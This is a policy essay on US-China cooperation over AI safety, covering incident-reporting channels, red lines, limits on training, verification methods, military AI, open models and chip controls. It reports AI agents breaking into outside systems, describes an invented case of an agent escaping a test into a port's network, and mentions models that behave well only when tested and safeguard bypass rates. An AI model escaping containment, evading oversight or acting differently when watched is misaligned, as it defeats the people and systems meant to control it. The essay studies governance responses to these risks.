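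Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, would go a little further. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he regards methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, as among the most valuable things the two countries could share. He admits that testing for an ability is sometimes close to building it. His rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure such percentages in advance, but delegates could still consider whether each proposed topic is likely to increase safety more than capability.

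By that standard, tests for loss of control are a better opening subject than tests for biological danger, even though they may sound more alarming. Someone planning an attack would gain little from a method for discovering that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. IAPS's list of safe topics includes technical details of tests for evading oversight, but not of tests for biological or cyber abilities. Sheehan gave similar examples at a Brookings event in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wanted experts to compare how they build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during a test.

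The United States has a selfish reason to help China improve its testing, because anyone can download many of China's best models. Knight and Singer cite American government research on a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. China also has reason to fix this, because criminals can use the same model against Chinese targets. But Chinese officials may resent a meeting that starts with an American ranking of their companies.

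The meetings should include the people who run the tests, and each side would need a security official with the authority to stop a discussion. The participants could first produce a common format for reporting results, covering the version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts, and how the testers checked that the questions were not in its training data. They could try the format on a harmless question, such as whether a model gives equally accurate medical advice in English and Chinese.

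### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants a chatbot to help a terrorist make a pathogen. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 subjects for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six were involved in unofficial AI talks or AI safety. The subjects with the highest combined ratings were preventing the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

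The former officials were more pessimistic. They saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was very small, with thirteen people drawn mostly from one diplomat's contacts. Still, these experienced negotiators considered nuclear risk one of the two most feasible subjects even though it is a difficult one. The presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons may have influenced them.

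Biology is probably the more manageable half of the misuse problem. Specialists from health agencies and from the companies that make DNA to order could compare how each country screens customers and their orders. They would leave out the known gaps in their screening, because terrorists could exploit a list of them. A short comparison of the two systems would be a realistic first product, and each government could use it to tighten its own rules without waiting for the other.

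Cyberattacks are a more difficult subject, since both governments carry them out. A flaw that lets a criminal into a hospital's network is as useful to an intelligence agency. The two governments also disagree about who counts as a non-state actor. American prosecutors have charged employees of private Chinese companies with hacking on behalf of the Chinese government.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), suggests identifying protected categories of critical infrastructure and exploring voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. A list that applied only to criminals would add little, because they are already breaking the law. Extending it to governments would restrict their own agencies, so it would no longer be an easy subject. In 2015 the US and Chinese governments promised not to steal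 trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

A more modest product would be a procedure for reporting flaws in open-source software that both countries use. Whoever found a flaw would tell the volunteers or companies that maintain the software, and both governments would stay silent until a repair was ready. Maintainers and cyber emergency teams would need to design the procedure together, because anyone who reads a report before the flaw is repaired could learn how to break in. Such reports can also serve as accusations. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

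### Parallel work or joint commitments

American and Chinese proposals from 2026 largely agree about these subjects. They differ more about what the governments should promise each other.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information that helped both do it better. He prefers this to a joint commitment partly because binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He also argues that a government that tests its models only as a concession to a foreign rival is likely to do it badly. Sharing information about precautions is useful even without a promise, he adds, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume that it is racing ahead without any.

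He does not expect American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust. He argues that a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which is some evidence of what it may do. But like the early Brookings–Tsinghua memos, such a conversation is better evidence of what the other side understands than of what it intends.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's idea and rule out bargaining. Officials and technical experts would meet regularly to share methods for dealing with a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda, and red lines might come up only after confidence had grown. They see the 2024 statement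 on nuclear weapons as a model, because each president endorsed a policy that his country would have followed anyway.

Parallel work has a weakness when a precaution would put a country that took it alone at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country's six-month delay for testing would benefit both countries by 2, because a disaster would harm both. A country that delayed alone would also lose 5 in the competition, leaving it 3 worse off, so neither would delay. If both delayed, neither would fall behind and each would gain 4. They can reach that result only if each has good reason to believe that the other will delay too. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

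Other Americans disagree with him in both directions. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the governments to discuss the speed of AI development. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against letting talks drift into enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. He suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead.

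Chinese authors tend to care more about the political conditions for talks. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington did the opposite just before the Shenzhen summit. The May 2026 survey of Chinese opinion *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University as saying China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment systems the United States had designed alone. Cai wants reciprocal exchanges on testing and incidents, and a role for developing countries. Sun Chenghao of CISS would build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed controls.

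Xiao thinks misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, but that effects on children, jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive subject and so the easiest one on which to show goodwill. An organiser who only wanted a friendly first meeting would choose child protection, but that would do little to prepare either government for an AI accident that looked like an attack.

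### A first meeting on incident notification

Nearly every proposed agenda includes some way of reporting incidents. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, looked to the Cold War for a model. Xiao would begin with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by sharing a little information about incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating everything each must disclose.

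Godek and Elmgren set out the fullest plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

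A first meeting could start with the seven design choices listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). They are the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, what kinds of incident count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether those reporting can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

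A national regulator collects reports to learn from accidents or enforce rules, but a channel between rivals is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. That purpose largely determines the other terms. One government would report to the other voluntarily and would not have to name the company at first. A near miss would count only if the other side might have noticed it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the proposed system as covering incidents that threaten national security. The delegates would have to translate that description into examples.

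Each delegation would need engineers from AI companies, a few cyber emergency specialists, and someone who could make commitments for the office running the channel. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know the most about advanced AI while governments have the power to act in a crisis.

The delegates could spend the first morning on a case that is already public, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Hugging Face platform. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain it. Each side would separately write the alert it would have wanted to receive, and the two sides would then compare their alerts. Nobody would have to reveal a secret, and the differences would show what each side considers urgent.

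In the afternoon, the delegates could discuss an invented case in which an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and enters the scheduling system of an American port. The agent changes nothing, and the company notices after three hours. The delegates might agree on a first alert like this one.

| Subject | What China sends | What China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the intrusion began, and whether the agent is still running | How the company's monitoring detected it |
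| Location | The port system, and the addresses the agent used | The layout of the company's own network |
| Way in | The account or software component to shut off | Working attack code |
| Model | Whether anyone else can download it | Its weights, training methods and test scores |
| Cause | A statement that it escaped during a test | The exact instructions and the purpose of the test |
| Follow-up | A contact on duty, and the time of the next message | The names of the engineers |

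The attack code is the most difficult item to share. The port's engineers could repair their system faster with the code, but if Chinese ports use the same software, China would be giving the United States a way into those ports. Naming the faulty component instead is a reasonable compromise.

Withholding the purpose of the test also makes it harder to believe that the incident was an accident, because American officials will wonder whether the company was teaching its agent to break into ports. China could promise a fuller account at a later review, once the agent was under control.

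The delegates could adapt the form in OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which is intended for use across countries, though China is not a member of the OECD and might prefer to use the questions without the OECD's name. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for advanced AI have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Those deadlines are too long for an emergency such as an attack on a port. The government would have to send the first alert within an hour or two of learning of the incident, even if most of the form was blank, and send its analysis of the causes weeks later.

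The meeting should leave some related work to other groups. *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates the response to an incident in progress from the sharing of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Mixing them would slow urgent messages and make each alert look like an attempt to gather intelligence. Chip controls and the question of whose models are safer would also have to wait for another meeting.

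The receiving side would also have to confirm receipt, report what its own engineers could see, and keep the alert confidential for an agreed period. Without that confidentiality, a company that feared press coverage in the rival country might not tell even its own government.

By the end of the day, the delegates could have a one-page form, a list of contacts and a schedule for test messages. At least one test should come without warning on a weekend night, so that the two governments find out whether anyone answers before they have a real incident to report.

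## AI safety subjects usually left for later

A government that sends a rival an incident alert gives up a little information. Agreement on the subjects that organisers usually postpone would require it to give up more, such as a weapon, a product, a technological lead or the right to make its own rules. The six that come up most often are binding red lines, limits on the pace or scale of AI development, verification of those limits, military uses beyond nuclear launch decisions, openly released models, and export controls on chips. Limits are much easier to study than to accept. Seismologists worked on detecting nuclear tests for decades before governments agreed to a complete ban, and AI experts can likewise study limits that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept today.

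### Binding red lines

The scientists in the IDAIS series agreed on red lines within months, but they could not bind a government. Trump opposes global rules on AI altogether, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

China has its own conditions. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that many readers took as a statement of China's terms. Under those terms, the two governments would first have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The United States would also have to show that any rules applied equally to its own companies, for instance by submitting them to outside audits.

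The first condition is sensible but hard to meet. A model that finds flaws in software is a weapon, a defensive tool and a commercial product, so each government can describe its own models as products and its rival's as threats. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it later.

The governments would also need a common way to measure when a model has reached a threshold. In June 2026 Trump ordered American security agencies to develop tests for dangerous cyber abilities, and developers may now give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. But the tests are classified, so American delegates could not tell their Chinese counterparts where the American threshold lies.

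Someone must then have the authority to enforce the line. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that can both evaluate an advanced model and make commitments on the state's behalf. The US government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. China divides responsibility among several ministries, the security services and the army, and also has no evaluator with clear authority.

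MacCarthy and Schonander quote two Americans who would still raise red lines early. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft as part of a crisis mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals expect too much of the next phase.

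### Limits on pace or scale

In September 2026 Bessent gave the usual American objection to slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The two countries would also disagree about the form of a limit. China has reason to prefer a fixed ceiling on the size of models, which would stop the leader first and let the other side catch up. The United States has reason to prefer a rule that slows both countries equally, because it would preserve the leader's advantage.

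Even advocates of limits on AI disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or verifying such limits. Four set no threshold. The other four would prohibit training runs above ceilings that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference.

An example gives a sense of the scale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), an auditor can calculate the computing a customer has used as

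computing used = peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. A training run on these chips would reach the lowest proposed ceiling in about three days. It would take about a month to reach another proposal's ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations, and nearly eight years to reach the highest. Delegates who agreed in principle to "limit large training runs" would therefore have settled very little, because the proposals differ so widely on how large a run to allow.

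Any numerical limit would also become outdated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers can do more with the same resources each year. They conclude that a fixed limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous abilities indefinitely. Such a limit could only give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

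The governments would need to decide when a limit on AI should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which favours such limits, considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent. One of its successors, New START, came within a month of expiring before the United States and Russia renewed it for five years, and Russia then suspended its participation. If a limit on AI lapsed, both countries might immediately resume the restricted work, with all the chips they had accumulated in the meantime.

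A government would also have to answer awkward questions at home first. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists several that American officials would face before even an interim deal: whether China could be hiding large data centres, what would happen if a Chinese company found a better algorithm or stole an American model during the slowdown, and what the United States should do with the time it gains.

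### Verifying a limit

Verification divides the parties because a thorough inspector could steal what they inspect. An advanced model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors would also face determined opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

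Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions.

| Question for the inspector | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the developer really do the work it declared? | Repeating samples of the work on secure computers |
| Did that work comply with the rules? | Tests of the model that disclose only a pass or a fail |
| Did known data centres do anything else? | Network taps, power meters, records kept by the chips |
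| Are there hidden data centres? | Chip inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence, satellite images |

A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks, so a good answer to three of the questions is not enough.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a method that mainly addresses the third question and also supplies evidence for the first.

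1. The two sides make sure that every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through one or more gateways, and that the building has no other means of communication.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet in which an operator could hide a message, such as connection numbers, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, each side first locks in a number of its own. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can control the result.
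3. The gateway computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the content. Only the hashes go to the inspector, and a device that splits the light in the cable gives the operator a copy, so that it can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later the inspector picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a separate secure computing facility, which checks that they match the hashes, repeats the declared calculations and compares the results. The inspector learns the outcome but does not see the data.

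Random checks work even when the traffic is enormous. If a share p of the records is false, k checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however many records there are.

The inspector therefore sees fingerprints, their arrival times and verdicts, but not customers' questions, the model's weights or the company's code. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, which matters a great deal between countries that suspect each other of tampering with hardware.

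The method cannot find an undeclared data centre or determine which work should be forbidden, and it does not directly detect secret work whose results stay inside the building. An operator could still hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, which Cankaya and colleagues regard as the largest unsolved problem. They have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

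That makes the method a good subject for joint research. Cankaya and colleagues say a demonstration could use one server to run a model, one gateway and one server for checking. If American and Chinese engineers used a model that anyone can download, neither side would expose anything valuable, and specialists from both countries could try to defeat the system. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification methods among the safer areas for rivals to study together. However, each side might conceal its best way to defeat the system, so each would still need to run its own tests on a method that survived the joint ones.

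Other methods vary in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that security features built into chips can support limited checks on a single chip but cannot yet verify a full training run. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews require no new technology, according to Baker and colleagues, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The British government's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential testing with Anthropic, so a government can gain experience with some of these tools before it negotiates.

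### Military uses beyond nuclear launch

The two presidents agreed in one sentence to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions, which neither was known to want to automate. But for their conventional forces, both militaries are buying systems whose whole advantage is speed. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries stayed out of an international declaration on responsible military AI.

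The two governments would need a shared definition of human control before either could make a useful promise, but the Brookings–Tsinghua experts define it in two incompatible ways. The governments would also need a way to detect breaches. If a drone fires on a ship, the victim can't tell whether an officer ordered the shot. A rule about movement would be easier to check. For example, two navies could agree to keep armed unmanned vessels a certain distance from crewed warships, and anyone with radar could see a violation.

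Melanie Sisson of Brookings would take up military AI sooner. Her *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* ranks military actions and responses involving AI by priority for regulation and looks for those on which the two countries might agree first. In a reply under the same title, Xiao (2025) praises the ranking and agrees that both countries have a special responsibility to protect civilians from military AI, but warns that their rivalry makes real dialogue difficult. Officers and lawyers could draft rules on military AI now, in unofficial talks, but only defence ministries could adopt them, and neither ministry is known to have a leading role in the present official dialogue.

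### Openly released models

Almost all of China's leading models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese companies use openness to embed their models in other countries' technology. Beijing would therefore see an American request to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its companies in the name of safety. The request would also be inconsistent, since the Trump administration encourages American open models for their "geostrategic value".

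American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Simon Willison, a software developer, recounts that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while maintaining that it had never advocated a ban on open models. The White House considered acting against Chinese open models after the company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, but American technology companies objected. The Center for American Progress notes that, as a result, Chinese open models face fewer restrictions in the United States than the most advanced American ones.

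China has the opposite complaint about closed models. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. No Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls giving China access "politically radioactive" in Washington. So each country would like the other to change its release policy, but neither is ready to offer changes to its own.

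A limit on open release would require an agreed test for which models are too dangerous to publish, and an authority in each country that could stop a publication. Safeguards that survive when a user modifies the model would also help, but researchers do not yet know how to build them reliably. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the problem of building such safeguards suitable for early technical exchanges, provided the United States does not use the talks to press China to abandon openness.

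Delaying agreement on the release of downloadable models is more harmful than delay on most subjects, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the governments agree on a release rule in 2029, it will do nothing about a dangerous model that a company published in 2027. But a breach of the rule is easy to detect, since anyone can download the model and test it.

### Chip export controls

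Tarun Chhabra led the American delegation that heard China's complaints about chip controls in Geneva. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Someone who believes this will not relax the controls as a minor concession to improve the mood of the talks. China sees the controls as the clearest evidence that American talk of shared safety conceals an effort to stay ahead.

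McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander would all keep export controls on chips out of safety talks entirely, although McGuire wants tighter controls and the other two take no side on that. They argue that governments can cooperate against a common danger while competing over chips. The Center for American Progress warns that delegates may be tempted to spend all their time on China's complaints about the controls and American complaints about distillation. Excluding the controls leaves time for safety but gives China nowhere to raise its main grievance, so its delegates may raise it anyway, as they did in Geneva.

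Trade talks could also, in theory, produce a deal that exchanges chips for safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander consider and reject one version, in which the United States would allow China more powerful chips and China would restrict its open models. A government that received chips could abandon its safety commitments the next day and keep using the chips for years.

Verification could make a trade less risky. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how customers use exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes a proposal for cloud companies to report twice a year how much computing each customer had used. Those reports would reveal a suspiciously large training run, though the total alone would not show what the customer had computed.

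American chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own industry. He thought those companies were many years behind. If he is right on both points, China still needs better chips but may not be willing to concede much for the ones on offer.

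The remaining position is to discuss export controls seriously, but in a separate forum. An unofficial U.S.-China dialogue on the digital economy has done this. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, with former officials, academics and business people from both countries. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits.

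The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) covers the dispute over export controls. Delegates from both sides accepted that American restrictions on advanced chips would most likely continue. They recommended that governments move from broad bans towards permits for uses that do not affect national security. They also proposed a joint technical group to clarify the criteria for export licences and set out how a company could get off a control list. They proposed similar treatment for the rare earths and magnets that China restricts, but as a separate matter.

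The delegates made their recommendations on AI safety independently of those on chips. They recommended that the two countries promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, promote red lines through the United Nations and elsewhere, and develop testing methods whose results both could use. They also wanted a dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from pressures in the wider relationship, and suggested moving the AI discussions into a separate forum.

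The meeting shows that unofficial delegates can discuss chips and safety in the same week without the talks on chips ruining the talks on safety. It is weaker evidence that governments could do so. Many participants came from industries that would gain from easier trade, and their agreement did not require either government to give anything up. A year later Washington tightened the controls, and neither government is known to have set up the technical group.

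Separate talks would still suit the governments best. China would have a place to raise its complaint, and safety specialists could keep working when the chip talks stalled. A dispute over chips could still disrupt the safety talks, since the same leaders oversee both. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the November chip restrictions to strain the whole relationship.

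### Capabilities advance faster than trust

The strongest objection to postponing these subjects is that there may not be time. American and Chinese nuclear experts needed three to five years to gain confidence in one another, and scientists around the South China Sea took eight years to arrange one survey voyage. Asia Society expects that even modest technical channels and confidence-building measures on AI will take at least one to two years to develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several generations of AI could appear before delegates trusted each other enough to discuss a limit.

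In 2026 this concern spread to the people who build the systems. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The same month, both companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' systems. They paused training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

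In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that is far too little in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable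 because he believes authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

Lifland's pause would be the kind of costly signal Kydd's theory recommends, since a country that only wanted to win would not stop. But the pausing country would risk much of a short lead on its first move, and Kydd advises smaller first steps when trust is low.

Defenders of postponement reply that making a demand too early can end the channel. Egypt insisted on discussing Israel's nuclear weapons, got no concession and lost the practical measures as well. If the United States or China made the incident channel conditional on a limit to AI development, they could end up with neither the channel nor the limit. This is a good argument against ultimatums, but not against raising the subject. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face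 attack and take questions, then ask directly whether China is open to ways of pacing AI development. If China refused, the two sides could still set up an emergency line.

Another reply is that the two sides may not need trust. The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest is enough, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The party probably worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors, so it has reason to ask how Washington would prevent this. The American government also began reviewing advanced American models before release in 2026, under a largely secret arrangement and without any promise from China.

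Self-interest is a less reliable basis for cooperation when a side that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in this position, and the employees who signed the letter acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically stop by itself. Governments face the same problem. They could solve it without trusting each other, but only if each could check what the other was doing.

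The employees asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate halt. Governments can start that work before settling who is ahead or what the limit should be. Baker and colleagues argue that political willingness may come suddenly, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, each of which led to rapid international cooperation. If an AI disaster had the same effect, leaders could rely only on the verification methods that engineers had already built and tested.
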